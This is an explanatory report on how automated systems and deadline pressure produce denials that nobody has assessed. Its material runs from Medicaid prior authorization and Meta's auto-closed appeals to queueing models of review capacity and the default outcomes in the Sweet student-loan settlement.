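# Automated denials under deadline pressure and the routing of high-risk cases to human review

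## What an unreviewed denial is and where it can arise

An unreviewed denial is a refusal issued without anyone assessing the merits of the case, even if someone signed it. The claimant may have asked for an unemployment benefit, an operation, a loan or the return of a disabled account. Public agencies, insurers, lenders and online platforms use software to sort such requests and to decide some of them. Unreviewed denials are a particular danger during a surge, when the cases needing review exceed review capacity, the number that available reviewers can properly assess in a given period. More claims can cause a surge, and so can fewer reviewers, as happened at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

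This sort of software is already common in American health insurance. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the association of US state insurance regulators, in which 84 percent of 93 insurers reported using AI or machine learning somewhere in their business. Among companies selling individual major medical cover, 68 percent were using or exploring it for approvals in prior authorization, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's consent before giving certain treatments. That figure includes plans and pilots, so the share with a working system is probably lower.

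The reasons for automating are practical. Reading files takes skilled people a long time, and many requests are plainly fine. MACPAC is the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes. Its chapter *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) cites vendors' reports of a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases, and a case study in which generative AI cut the time to draft a request letter for orthopaedic surgery from between one and two hours to ten minutes. Faster drafting may also lead to more letters. States and plans told the commission that automatically approving simple requests leaves reviewers more time for complex ones.

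Deadlines exist because a patient who waits a month for a decision goes without treatment for that month, much as if the insurer had refused the request. A 2024 federal rule, with provisions taking effect in 2026 and 2027, cuts the time Medicaid managed care plans have to make a decision from 14 days to 7. The rule adds no reviewers, and one plan's representative told MACPAC that plans may struggle to meet the deadlines without further advances in automation.

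### The path of a case

In an invented example, a doctor asks a patient's Medicaid plan to approve a powered wheelchair and sends a form, a diagnosis and some clinical notes.

A health plan checks whether a request is complete before considering whether the patient needs what was requested. If the doctor's office forgot to include the notes, the plan can ask for them or deny the request. A denial at this step is a procedural denial, meaning one issued for a missing document, form or interview, with no finding on entitlement. Software can issue one without human involvement. One state told MACPAC that its system automatically denies incomplete requests, as well as requests for services that need no authorization, then notifies the provider of the reason and directs it to resubmit. The effect is mild for a clinic with billing staff, which can send the notes the same day. Someone applying alone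 for a benefit, perhaps without a stable address, may well take the same denial as final.

A complete request goes on to automated rules or to a scoring model, which gives the case a risk score, a number expressing how likely it is to be fraudulent, ineligible or unprofitable. If the institution has set the software to refuse cases above a certain score, a higher score is enough to produce a denial that nobody has read. The main alternative is approve-only automation, in which software may approve a case but must send every possible denial to a person. All the interviewees who told MACPAC that they let software make decisions said their tools worked this way. They were describing their own systems, though, and none of MACPAC's interviewees reported having developed metrics for how automated prior authorization tools perform.

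Routing determines whether software or a person decides a case, and which person. A prescription request might go to a pharmacist, and a wheelchair request to someone who knows about mobility. During a surge, the wheelchair request may then wait in that person's queue until the last permitted day. The default outcome is what happens to a case if nobody decides it by the deadline. Depending on the rule behind the deadline, the claim might be granted, refused, or left pending with the institution in breach. If the default is refusal, missing the deadline triggers the denial, possibly without anyone having opened the file.

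Now suppose that the request does reach a clinician, but in a batch of sixty, each with a proposed denial, and the clinician signs them all at once. This is nominal review, a sign-off by a person who lacked the time or information to assess the case. All sixty are unreviewed denials, although each record has a qualified person's name on it and looks the same as the record of a careful reading. MACPAC identifies this risk, and also the risk that the way a system presents a request may bias the reviewer towards agreeing with the software. In practice, nominal review can be hard to distinguish from real review. Two minutes may be enough for a one-page request but not for a file of three hundred pages, so a time log alone is not always enough to tell whether anyone assessed the merits.

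The plan then sends a notice with the outcome and the reason, and the patient can appeal. Institutions often track the reversal rate, the share of appealed denials that the appeal body overturns. On appeal, a person should finally look at what the earlier steps missed, but software can close appeals too, and one such case is well documented.

In May 2023 a user reported an Instagram post that denied the Holocaust. Meta left the post up, the user appealed, and Meta's systems closed the appeal automatically, without anyone reading it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, traced the closure to automation policies Meta had introduced at the start of the pandemic. These policies closed certain review jobs to reduce the volume reaching human reviewers, while keeping open reports that were potentially "high-risk". In its response to the case, *Holocaust Denial Post*, Meta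 confirmed that the pandemic measures included closing appeals "that were not prioritized for review". It added that it had since changed the configuration and kept the old COVID-19 label only because changing it would have been technically difficult. The Board, however, described the policies as still in force more than three years after the pandemic began.

A human reviewer might not have decided this case correctly. Users had reported the post six times, and in two of those instances human reviewers examined it and found no violation. Meta later decided that the post broke its rules. The chance that human review leads to a correct decision depends on the reviewer. In a later ruling on a disabled Instagram account, the Oversight Board (2026) called for fair appeals, with priority for human review in edge cases.

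### Rules, predictions and generated text

People often use "AI" to mean rules-based, predictive and generative tools alike, but the differences matter for denials. A rules-based tool follows if-then statements written by people, such as "if the patient has this diagnosis and cannot use a manual wheelchair, approve." MACPAC found that the states and plans it interviewed most often use this kind. Predictive AI looks for patterns in past cases to forecast the outcome of a new one. Many risk scores come from such models, though a simple table of points can also produce one. Generative AI produces text or other content, and its work in Medicaid is largely clerical, such as turning free-text requests into structured data or summarising reviewers' notes.

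Each kind fails differently. With a written rule, an auditor can trace a refusal to the line that caused it, but a mistake in that line affects every case the line applies to. A beneficiary advocate told MACPAC that a critical coding error in one state's algorithm led to denials of care for large numbers of people. A predictive model may have no such line, and a state representative told the commission that AI is not auditable in the way that traditional prior authorization is. The model can also err for whole groups of people if its training data do not resemble them. A generative tool may never refuse anyone itself, but it can leave the decisive fact out of a summary, and a reviewer who reads only the summary will then sign a denial in good faith.

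Interviewees disagreed about how much of this automation a regulator should cover. Some warned that loose definitions would lead to over-regulation of basic clinical algorithms or under-regulation of riskier models. Advocates for providers and beneficiaries wanted a broad definition, because a narrow one could lead policymakers to overlook the harm that plain rules can do. The advocates seem to be right about unreviewed denials, because a timer or a completeness check can cause a denial without any AI.

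### Three meanings of "high-risk"

Many policies include a promise of human review for "high-risk" cases, but the promise means little unless we know whose risk it refers to.

For a claimant, a high-risk case is one in which a wrongful denial would do grave or irreversible harm, as it would to the patient who cannot leave bed without the wheelchair. Fraud investigators use the same term for a case with a high fraud score, where the risk is to the payer's money. If an agency uses the fraud meaning to route cases to human review, its reviewers will spend their time on suspected fraud, while software alone will decide the claim of a dialysis patient with a spotless record. A case can meet both definitions, as when a family with no savings has its only income flagged for fraud. That case is high-risk for the family because of the harm a mistaken denial would do, regardless of the fraud score.

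European law also uses "high-risk" to describe systems rather than cases. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists uses of AI that count as high-risk and, with some exceptions, carry legal duties. These duties begin to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, systems that evaluate creditworthiness (except for fraud detection), and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

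The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives worked examples of which systems count as high-risk. A system that assesses and ranks unemployment claims when an agency is short of processing capacity counts, but one that only indicates which office or official should assess a claim does not. Software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud counts even if a human case handler then takes over, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Software for managing health insurance claims falls outside the insurance entry, and software for handling complaints after a loan decision is also excluded. These examples may change, because they belong to draft guidelines that were open for consultation until 23 June 2026 (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*).

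A case can therefore be high-risk in one of the three senses but not the other two. For example, a private insurer's claims software might refuse to pay for a cancer drug for a patient with a low fraud score. The harm would be grave, but the patient would not be under suspicion, and the software may well fall outside the European category.

One of the Commission's exemptions keeps a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler out of the high-risk category, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. When cases surge, that review is likely to be among the first steps handlers skip.

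### Two kinds of error

A denial is wrongful if the claimant was entitled to what they claimed, and an approval is wrongful if they were not. No system that decides thousands of cases avoids both errors. If the quality of information stays the same, a stricter threshold for approval reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful denials.

Wrong approvals and wrong denials harm different people. If a health plan wrongly approves a wheelchair, the plan pays for it with money from taxpayers or people who pay premiums, but if it wrongly refuses one, the patient stays in bed. Wrong approvals therefore directly affect the budget of the institution that sets the threshold, while wrong denials affect the institution mainly through appeals, complaints and regulators. A wrong approval can also hurt the recipient, since an agency may later reclaim a benefit it paid in error from a family that has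 already spent it. The parties are different again on a platform. In the Instagram case, the person who lost the appeal had reported the post, and leaving it up harmed the people it maligned.

Wrongful denials are also harder to detect than wrongful approvals. A payer can audit the payments it has made, but a wrongful denial leaves no payment to audit and comes to light when a claimant appeals or an outsider investigates. In 2022, for example, the inspector general of the US health department reported that private Medicare plans had incorrectly denied prior authorization requests. On the cost of wrongful approvals, MACPAC cites estimates of wasteful spending in US health care that run from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year. That range is too wide to rely on any one figure, and much of the waste may not involve wrongful approvals.

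Delay itself can do harm, and an institution can choose who bears it. Under provisional approval, the institution grants payment or permission while the decision is pending and can withdraw it later. The claimant has the payment or permission during the wait, while the payer risks paying money it cannot recover.

An unreviewed denial is not necessarily wrongful. Software that refuses a duplicate claim is probably right, and even a careful clinician can refuse a patient who was entitled to treatment. But without review, no one has a chance to catch a mistake before the denial notice goes out. No one knows how many mistakes are missed for this reason. According to MACPAC, no study has yet compared rates of denials, or of wrongful denials, with and without automation.

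## What happens to review time when cases outrun reviewers

Whether a reviewer has time to assess a case depends on how many other cases are waiting. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes this with three quantities. The arrival rate is the number of cases that reach the reviewers in a given period. The service rate, or review capacity, is the number they can finish in that period if they are never idle. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the service rate.

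In this invented example, a benefits agency receives 8,000 claims in a normal week. Software settles 60 percent and sends the other 40 percent, or 3,200, to reviewers. Together the reviewers work 1,200 hours a week, and a proper review takes 20 minutes on average, so they can review 3,600 cases a week. Their utilisation is 3,200 divided by 3,600, or 89 percent.

### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

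A queue can still form even though the agency could review 400 more cases than it gets, because claims arrive unevenly, some files take longer than others, and a reviewer with nothing to do on Monday morning cannot save that time for Thursday afternoon. As utilisation approaches one, reviewers have less spare time to absorb a busy spell.

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that vary at random around an average (in technical terms, they follow an exponential distribution). If t is the average review time and u is utilisation, the average wait before a review begins is:

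wait = t × u / (1 − u)

With 20-minute reviews, the wait is 20 minutes at 50 percent utilisation, 80 minutes at 80 percent, three hours at 90 percent, more than six hours at 95 percent and 33 hours at 99 percent. Between 90 and 95 percent, the reviewer's workload barely rises, but the spare time halves, so the wait roughly doubles.

Waits are much shorter when a team shares one queue, because a case waits only if everyone is busy. If thirty people supply the agency's 1,200 hours, the same assumptions give an average wait of under three minutes at 89 percent utilisation and about an hour at 99 percent. But a large team gets little warning that it is running out of capacity, because its queue stays short until almost none is left.

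Two offices with the same utilisation can have different waits. *Capacity Control in a Single-Server Diagnostic--Treatment Queue with Heterogeneous Treatment Modes* (2026), a mathematical model of a clinic with new and referred patients, shows that delay also depends on how much service times vary. If four in five of the agency's files take ten minutes and the rest take an hour, the average is 20 minutes, but a case will wait twice as long for a single reviewer, on average, as it would if every file took exactly 20.

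### What a deadline adds

Suppose claims double to 16,000 a week. If the software still sends 40 percent to review, 6,400 cases go to reviewers who can handle 3,600, and the backlog grows by 2,800 a week. Without a deadline, the agency can work through the backlog after the surge. A normal week leaves room for only 400 extra cases, so the agency needs seven weeks to clear the backlog from one week of doubled claims.

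A deadline limits how long the queue can get. If the agency must decide every case within seven days, as the new federal rule requires of Medicaid managed care plans, the queue can hold no more than a week's work, or 3,600 cases. If the queue starts empty, the agency reaches that limit about nine days into the surge, or about 18 days with a 14-day deadline. Hospitals face a similar limit. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, note that when patients cannot wait, because of an emergency or a lack of space, high utilisation means the hospital treats fewer of them.

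Once the queue is full, the agency has to find more reviewer hours, miss deadlines, send fewer cases to people, or give up proper review for some or all of the cases. Two formulas give the size of the shortfall. Let a be the number of cases that arrive each week, r the share that the software sends to review, H the reviewers' hours and t the hours that a proper review takes. If a reviewer must sign every case in time, then:

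average review time = H / (a × r)

If reviewers instead take the full time t over each case they open, some cases go unread:

unreviewed share = 1 − H / (t × a × r)

A result of zero or less means the reviewers can keep up. In the normal week they have 22.5 minutes for each case and need 20. When claims double, they have 11.25 minutes. If they still spend 20 minutes on each case, they leave 2,800 cases unread, or 44 percent of those sent to them.

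| Week | Cases sent to review | Minutes per case if reviewers sign every case | Cases unread if each review takes 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: 8,000 claims, 40% sent to review | 3,200 | 22.5 | none |
| Claims double, 40% sent | 6,400 | 11.25 | 2,800 (44%) |
| Claims double, 50% sent | 8,000 | 9 | 4,400 (55%) |
| Claims double, 60% sent | 9,600 | 7.5 | 6,000 (62.5%) |
| Normal claims, half the reviewer hours | 3,200 | 11.25 | 1,400 (44%) |

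Losing half the reviewer hours has the same effect on review time as a doubling of claims.

The share of claims sent to review may well rise during a surge. A recession brings in first-time applicants with irregular earnings and missing papers, and software that settles routine claims will pass more of their claims to a person. If the share rises from 40 to 60 percent while claims double, the reviewers' workload triples.

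An agency can also send a smaller share of claims to human review. To keep its 20-minute reviews with 16,000 claims, it would have to send only 22.5 percent of them to people and let software decide the rest. Unless it uses approve-only automation, the agency may only have moved unreviewed denials out of the reviewers' queue, so that the formula no longer counts them. Neither formula gives the number of unreviewed denials, because an unread file becomes an unreviewed denial only if the agency denies the claim.

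The shortfall is 44 percent whether the agency reviews fewer cases or spends less time on each, but the records look different. With 20-minute reviews, 2,800 files have no reviewer's name on them, and a manager can count them. With 11-minute reviews, all 6,400 files are signed, though some of the reviews will be nominal. Most offices would probably fall in between. At 15 minutes each, for example, the reviewers would get through 4,800 cases and leave 1,600.

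The average also does not show which cases lose the most time. In the earlier mix of ten-minute and one-hour files, suppose reviewers must sign all 6,400 and still give each short file its ten minutes. The short files then take 853 of the 1,200 hours, leaving about 16 minutes for each file that needs an hour. A claimant with a long medical history is likely to have a one-hour file.

### When to stop checking a case

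The length of a proper review, which we have so far treated as fixed, depends in practice on when the reviewer decides to stop. A reviewer can nearly always check one more thing, such as by calling the clinic or asking for older payslips. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) worked out the best rule for when to stop. In their model, customers arrive in a stream, and the person serving them runs a series of tests to find out each customer's type, which for a benefits agency could be "entitled" or "not entitled". Any test can give the wrong answer, and each one delays the people still in line.

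The best rule is to keep testing while the estimated chance that the customer is of a given type lies within an interval, and to decide once it falls outside. The interval depends on the length of the queue and the number of tests already run. It should shrink as the queue grows, so the person testing should decide with less certainty.

To illustrate the effect on errors with invented numbers, suppose that half of all claimants are entitled and each check is right four times in five. After one unfavourable check, the chance that the claimant is entitled falls from 50 to 20 percent. A second brings it to 6 percent and a third to 1.5 percent. On a quiet day, the reviewer might keep checking while the chance is between 5 and 95 percent. The reviewer then denies a claim only when unfavourable results outnumber favourable ones by three, and 1.5 percent of those denials are wrongful. If a surge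 narrows the interval to between 25 and 75 percent, the same reviewer, no less skilled or careful, denies a claim after a single unfavourable check, and 20 percent of the denials are wrongful.

This calculation assumes the checks are independent. If two doctors' letters both copy the same mistaken record, the second adds almost no evidence, and the real error rate on a quiet day will be higher than 1.5 percent.

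Alizamir and colleagues also found that congestion sometimes means the person should decide against the test results. This can make sense when the odds before testing are far from even. If only one claimant in ten in some group is entitled, a favourable check raises a member's chance from 10 to 31 percent. A reviewer with time would check again. A reviewer who had to stop there would deny the claim, even though the only evidence about that particular claimant was favourable.

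In an office that uses risk scores, a reviewer's starting odds may come from the score. The more reviewers check, the less the score affects the outcome, and they check less during a surge. The score would therefore have more influence in a surge even if reviewers never deferred to it and weighed all their evidence correctly.

"Best" in these models means the lowest total cost of errors and delay, so the answer depends on the cost assigned to an error. Guo, Jasin and Lin (2026), in *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification*, let that cost differ between types of case. They study an organisation that puts each case to one or more large language models and decides after each answer whether to ask another. A further query is worthwhile only if the expected gain in accuracy covers its fee and its "congestion price", the extra waiting it imposes on all other cases. A higher penalty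 for mistakes makes another query worthwhile over a wider range of doubt. By this logic, a high-risk case should get more checks than an ordinary one, even in a surge. But if the agency counts only its own costs, and a wrongful denial costs it little, the agency's best rule will stop checking high-risk cases early too.

If software takes over the reading when reviewers run short, cases may still have to wait, because queries to models on shared servers also queue. In one set of numerical experiments by Guo and colleagues, which used simulated cases rather than real claims, a policy that accounted for congestion cut total costs by 5.8 percent on average, and by up to 24.4 percent, compared with one based only on each query's processing time.

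*Search Under Accumulated Pressure* (Alizamir, De Véricourt and Sun, 2022) presents a later model, in which undecided tasks pile up in front of a single decision-maker. In this model, the decision-maker should relieve the pressure at first by deciding some of the waiting tasks without examining them, and later by cutting short the examination in progress. These match the agency's two options, leaving files unread and shortening reviews. The decision-maker knows only the starting odds for an unexamined task. If most claims are valid, and a wrongful approval is no worse than a wrongful denial, the sensible decision on an unread claim is therefore to approve it.

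People do not follow these rules closely. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports a laboratory test in which participants stopped checking too soon when the queue was short and too late when it was long. This caused more errors and more congestion than necessary. If reviewers behave the same way, some will keep reading carefully during a surge while the cases waiting behind them pass their deadlines.

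### How people work under load

The agency also assumes in its arithmetic that reviewers work at a constant speed. Kc and Terwiesch tested that assumption on two kinds of work at a large American teaching hospital.

The first was moving patients around the building. Kc and Terwiesch analysed 17,000 trips, which took 13 minutes on average, and allowed for differences in route, equipment, time of day and worker. When the share of workers who were busy rose by 20 percent, trips took about 3 percent less time. If the same relationship held for a doubling of load, which is far beyond what they measured, trips would take about 11 percent less time, while the invented agency needs to save 44 percent.

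The second was heart and chest surgery, with 2,740 patients admitted between 2003 and 2006, who stayed 12.9 days on average. A 10 percent rise in the number of patients relative to beds was associated with stays about 20 percent shorter, but patient numbers varied so little that only a small fraction of stays changed by more than a day. Leaving hospital early was associated with a small increase in mortality.

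The two results plausibly differ because a worker moving a patient has to finish the trip, whereas a hospital can send a patient home early. Reviewing a file seems closer to deciding when to discharge a patient, because a reviewer can stop at any page and still sign. Neither group of workers was deciding claims, so the percentages should not be applied to claim review.

*Load effect on service times* (2019), by Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues, separates changes in how fast people work from changes in how much work they do on each case. A reviewer might finish a case in 11 minutes by reading the whole file quickly or by skipping the clinical notes, but only skipping the notes leaves out evidence.

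The extra speed did not last at the teaching hospital. After four hours in which the share of busy workers was 10 percentage points above normal, trips took about 0.9 percent longer. In the surgery unit, a week with load one percentage point above average lengthened a stay by about 2 percent, or six hours. Kc and Terwiesch also linked a 10 percent increase in overwork to a 2 percent increase in the likelihood of death. If a surge lasting several weeks left the agency's reviewers so tired that they needed 22 minutes for a proper review, the unread share would rise from 44 to 49 percent even if claims did not increase further.

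*Past the Point of Speeding Up* describes a similar limit across a sample of hospitals. As occupancy rises, stays first lengthen, then shorten, and then lengthen again once staff can no longer make up for the load by working harder. The study estimates that adding flexible staff at busy times could have saved these hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months. The agency would need about 930 extra reviewer hours a week to keep reviews at 20 minutes through the surge. Covering those hours with overtime would bring the existing reviewers to an average of over 70 hours a week, so nearly all of the extra time would have to come from other people.

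Workload can also affect what people write down. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, studied records from the trauma department of a large urban hospital. Savin reported in a talk on the research that the busier the discharging physician was, the smaller the share of patients with "high-severity" status in the hospital's payment records. This held after the researchers allowed for differences between patients. One plausible explanation is that busy physicians documented less of what was wrong with their patients.

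Documentation also takes time away from the decision. In *Physicians' Responses to Time Pressure* (2025), a laboratory experiment in the Czech Republic, medical students played hospital doctors. The quality of treatment fell when they worked under time pressure and also had to complete documentation. Claims reviewers often have to both decide a case and record the reasons the claimant will need for an appeal.

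## What happens to a case when the deadline passes

When an agency is overloaded, some files will reach their deadline unopened. The default outcome, which can be set by a statute, a regulation or a lawsuit settlement, then decides the case. The default also determines what the agency gains or loses by not responding, which affects how it treats the files it has no time to read.

### What the law makes of silence

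Sometimes a missed deadline counts as a denial. Under the US Federal Tort Claims Act, someone harmed by a federal employee's negligence must file a claim with the agency before suing. If the agency does not decide within six months, the claimant may treat the claim as finally denied and sue, or keep waiting. This "deemed denial" stops an agency from blocking a lawsuit by doing nothing, but it is of little use to a claimant who cannot afford to sue.

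Medicare, the US public health programme for older and disabled people, also treats a late answer as a refusal, but the patient does not have to request the next review. A private Medicare Advantage plan must send an appeal to an independent reviewer if it misses the deadline or upholds its own refusal on time. Under Part D, which covers prescription drugs, plans must also forward late appeals, but a patient whose plan refuses on time generally has to request the outside review. A Part D patient can therefore be better off if the plan misses the deadline than if it refuses on time without reading the file.

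The Fair Credit Reporting Act makes the credit bureau responsible for verifying any item a consumer disputes in a credit report. The bureau has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if the consumer sends more information during that time. It must then correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify.

Under the European Union's Services Directive, a business that needs an authority's permission to provide a service is deemed to have it if the authority does not respond in time. A member state can choose another default if an overriding public interest, such as the interests of third parties, justifies it. The authority may extend the period once if the case is complex, but it must notify the applicant, with reasons, before the original period ends. If the authority still has not responded when the extension ends, the default applies.

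European countries have their own general rules on "administrative silence". In France, two months of silence has in principle meant acceptance since a 2013 reform, but the exceptions are broad, and silence on most requests for money still means refusal. In Spain, silence on an application generally counts as approval unless another law provides otherwise, and any later decision can only confirm the approval. Silence on an appeal normally means refusal, but if the appeal is against a refusal by silence, a second missed deadline generally counts as approval.

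### Eighteen months without a decision

An institution may also leave a claim pending indefinitely. This happened in a student-loan programme that later completely changed its default outcome for undecided claims. Under the borrower defense rule, people can ask the US Department of Education to cancel a federal student loan if their school misled them. Few did so until 2015, when Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain with more than 70,000 students, collapsed. By January 2017 borrowers had filed 72,877 applications, of which the Department had approved 31,773 and found 245 ineligible.

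The Department issued no decisions from June 2018 to December 2019. *Order Denying Class Settlement, to Resume Discovery, and to Show Cause* (Alsup, 2020), by the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuit, reports that about 106,000 applications were waiting when decisions stopped and 210,168 a year later. Undecided applications stayed open, and the applicants still owed the debt.

Seven borrowers, including Theresa Sweet, sued in June 2019. The case was called *Sweet v. DeVos*, and later *Sweet v. Cardona* and *Sweet v. McMahon* as education secretaries changed. The borrowers wanted the Department to start deciding claims again, whether it granted or refused them. They did not ask the court to cancel their loans. The court let them represent about 160,000 people in the same position.

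The Department told the court that the claims were complex and took time, but the borrowers' lawyers later found another explanation in its internal papers. *[Proposed] Supplemental Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Jaramillo, Torchiana and colleagues, 2021) cites a presentation recording a "policy decision" in 2018 to hold back denials until approvals could go out as well. Approvals were waiting for a formula for how much of each loan to cancel. One official testified that sending only denials might have discouraged people with valid claims from applying. If this account is right, more reviewers would not have ended the delay, although the unit was also short of staff and its director had repeatedly asked for more.

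### The form letters

The Department resumed deciding applications on 11 December 2019 with 16,045 decisions, of which 15,256, or 95.1 percent, were denials. By August 2020 it had denied 118,300 of the 131,800 applications it had decided, or 89.8 percent. Among the borrowers covered by the lawsuit, the denial rate was 94.4 percent.

It used four form letters for the denials. One went to a borrower named Y. Colon, who had made four allegations against Sanford-Brown College. The letter rejected each allegation for "Insufficient Evidence", with no analysis. New York's attorney general had already sued the college, and Colon had received a restitution cheque as a result. The letter listed the attorney general's evidence among the material considered. To request reconsideration, Colon had to explain why the decision was wrong without knowing the reasoning behind it.

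Jaramillo and colleagues cite internal documents and sworn testimony on how reviewers worked. Trained reviewers had to complete at least five cases an hour, and the Department wanted the unit to reach 5,000 a week. Except for one type of Corinthian claim, front-line reviewers could reject an application but could not approve it, the reverse of approve-only automation. They had to pass promising cases to senior lawyers, and those cases did not count towards the target for clearing the backlog.

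The director testified that the unit decided cases before it had finished reviewing the evidence about a school, because that was the only way to keep up the pace. So human reviewers probably opened many of these files without the evidence needed to assess them. No court ruled on whether the reviews were adequate, because the lawsuit later settled.

An earlier attempt to settle had failed because of the letters. In April 2020 the two sides agreed that the Department would issue "final decisions" on the pending claims within 18 months of the court's final approval, with penalties for missing the deadline. The borrowers' lawyers said they had not known about the form letters when they negotiated. The Department argued that the letters were final decisions, and that it would never have accepted 18 months if the agreement had required more. At its target of 5,000 a week, the Department could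 have disposed of 160,000 claims in 32 weeks.

In October 2020, Alsup refused to approve the settlement. Each side had understood "final decision" differently, so in his view they had never reached an agreement. If he had imposed the borrowers' meaning, the Department could have appealed, and the timetable would have been lost. He also saw strong signs of pretext, because the Department had justified its delay by saying each claim needed careful analysis, but was now issuing denials very quickly with no visible analysis. Alsup ordered it to hand over evidence on how it had produced the denial letters and whether the difficulty of the work had caused the delay. Soon afterwards, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Sweet v. Cardona*, the Department promised to issue no more denials.

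### A new default of full relief

Under a new administration, the two sides reached another settlement in June 2022. Alsup (2022) approved it that November in *Order Granting Final Settlement Approval*. The Department agreed to withdraw the denials it had issued between December 2019 and October 2020 and treat those applications as if it had never refused them, according to *FAQs for the Sweet v. McMahon Settlement* by the Project on Predatory Student Lending, a legal organisation that represents the borrowers.

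About 200,000 borrowers who had attended any of 151 listed schools were to receive full relief without individual review. The Department would cancel the relevant loans, refund past payments made to it and have the debt removed from the borrowers' credit reports. It did this because it had found signs of misconduct at the schools, credibly alleged in some cases and proven in others, and because it wanted to clear a large part of the backlog at once.

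Borrowers from other schools who had applied by 22 June 2022 were to receive individual decisions between July 2023 and July 2025. Reviewers had to apply presumptions in the borrowers' favour. The Department had once been able to leave claims undecided without consequence, but now, if it missed a borrower's deadline, that borrower would get full relief.

The Department met nearly all of these deadlines. By July 2025 it had approved 37,916 claims and issued 25 outright denials, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Tenth Quarterly Report under Settlement Agreement* (2025). The report listed only 47 people due full relief because their decisions were late. The deadline alone does not explain the high approval rate, because the presumptions also made claims easier to grant.

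Under the same agreement, borrowers who missed a deadline were denied automatically. If the Department found an application deficient, it sent a notice asking the borrower to revise and resubmit it within six months. If the borrower did not respond, the notice became a final denial. This happened to 5,338 people, more than 200 times the number the Department refused outright. Borrowers receive no further notice when this happens, according to the Project on Predatory Student Lending. The figures do not separate people with weak claims from those who missed an email.

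A contractor's mistake shows how much the default can matter. The contractor reported sending 41 of these notices, but because of data-loading errors they never went out. The U.S. Department of Education's *Ninth Quarterly Report under Settlement Agreement* (2025) records that the 41 borrowers were entitled to full relief because the Department had not sent the notices by its own deadline. Under a rule that counted only the borrower's silence, they could have lost their claims without knowing they had to act.

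### The missed deadlines of 2026

The settlement also covered people who applied after the two sides signed it but before the court approved it, a period of just under five months. The Department had until 28 January 2026 to decide their claims, and anyone without a decision by then would get full relief. Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, reported that about 207,000 people filed roughly 251,000 applications in that period. No comparable period since 2020 had brought as many as 50,000. The announced promise of a decision or full relief plausibly drew in many of the applicants.

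*Opening Brief for Appellants* (Shumate, Raab and Janda, 2026), filed by the Department's lawyers on appeal, gives the government's account of its difficulties. The borrower-defense unit had 33 lawyers when the court approved the settlement. Congress refused the Department's requests for extra money two years in a row. After the unit gathered evidence on a school, a reviewer had to examine each application individually and write a detailed letter for each denial. By January 2025 the unit was deciding about 1,500 applications a month. At that rate, the roughly 190,000 still undecided at the deadline would have taken more than ten years.

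In July 2025 Congress gave the Department's student aid office another $1 billion. The Department planned to hire hundreds of lawyers, who could start deciding claims in about July 2026 and finish a year later. In November 2025 it asked the court to extend the deadline by 18 months. Borrowers would not have to make payments on the relevant loans while they waited.

In December, Alsup refused to extend the deadline for applicants from the 151 listed schools, who made up about 80 percent of the group. He gave the Department until 15 April 2026 to decide the other applications, about 19,000 of which were outstanding. The government objected that its roughly 40 lawyers could not decide 170,000 applications in the six weeks left before the January deadline. Each lawyer would have had to decide about 140 applications per working day, spending less than three and a half minutes on each in an eight-hour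 day.

The Department asked again for a delay on 22 January, six days before the main deadline. A new judge, Haywood Gilliam, refused on 24 February, after the deadline had passed. The Project on Predatory Student Lending's *Court Denies ED's Motion for Delay of Borrower Defense Settlement* (2026) quotes his finding that the Department had waited "until the eleventh hour". An appeals court declined in March to suspend the ruling, and the April deadline passed too.

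The Ninth Circuit rejected the Department's appeal in *Sweet v. McMahon* on 17 July 2026. The three judges held unanimously that the number of applications was not a changed circumstance that justified altering the settlement. The Department knew of about 179,000 applicants in September 2022, when it asked for final approval, and of more than 205,000 by February 2023. It then repeatedly assured the trial court that it was aware of the deadlines, and it gave no sign of trouble before November 2025. The Department said it had been seeking money from Congress, but this did not explain those assurances.

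The Department had decided about 60,000 of the 250,000 applications by the January deadline. More than 170,000 borrowers were due relief because it had not decided their applications in time, according to the Project on Predatory Student Lending's *Appeals Court Rejects Department of Education's Bid To Delay Sweet Settlement Relief* (2026). The number of borrowers is lower than the 190,000 undecided applications at least partly because some people filed more than one. The Department put the cost of this relief at more than $11 billion in cancelled debt and $600 million in refunds.

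One of these borrowers, Jessica Feindt, applied in 2022. She said a recruiter at the University of Phoenix had wrongly told her that graduate programmes in Michigan would accept her degree. WNYC's *450K borrowers say they were ripped off* reported in late July 2026 that her student debts had just disappeared from her account. A Department spokesperson told the programme that the settlement had "imposed an unrealistic deadline".

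### Whether a favourable default prevents unread denials

A default of approval removes the gain from silence, but it can make a hasty denial more attractive. Suppose an agency has a claim worth $10,000 and no time to read it before the deadline. If silence means approval, doing nothing costs $10,000. A form denial costs almost nothing to send. The expected cost of the denial, leaving aside the work of handling appeals, is:

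cost of an unread denial = share of refused claimants who appeal × share of appeals that succeed × value of the claim

If one refused claimant in five appeals and half of those appeals succeed, a denial costs the agency an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $1,000. These numbers are invented, but denial remains cheaper than silence unless every refused claimant appeals and wins. An agency that considered only its own budget would therefore deny the claim without reading it. If the default were denial, such an agency would face the same $1,000 cost without having to send a letter, and the claim would still be denied unread.

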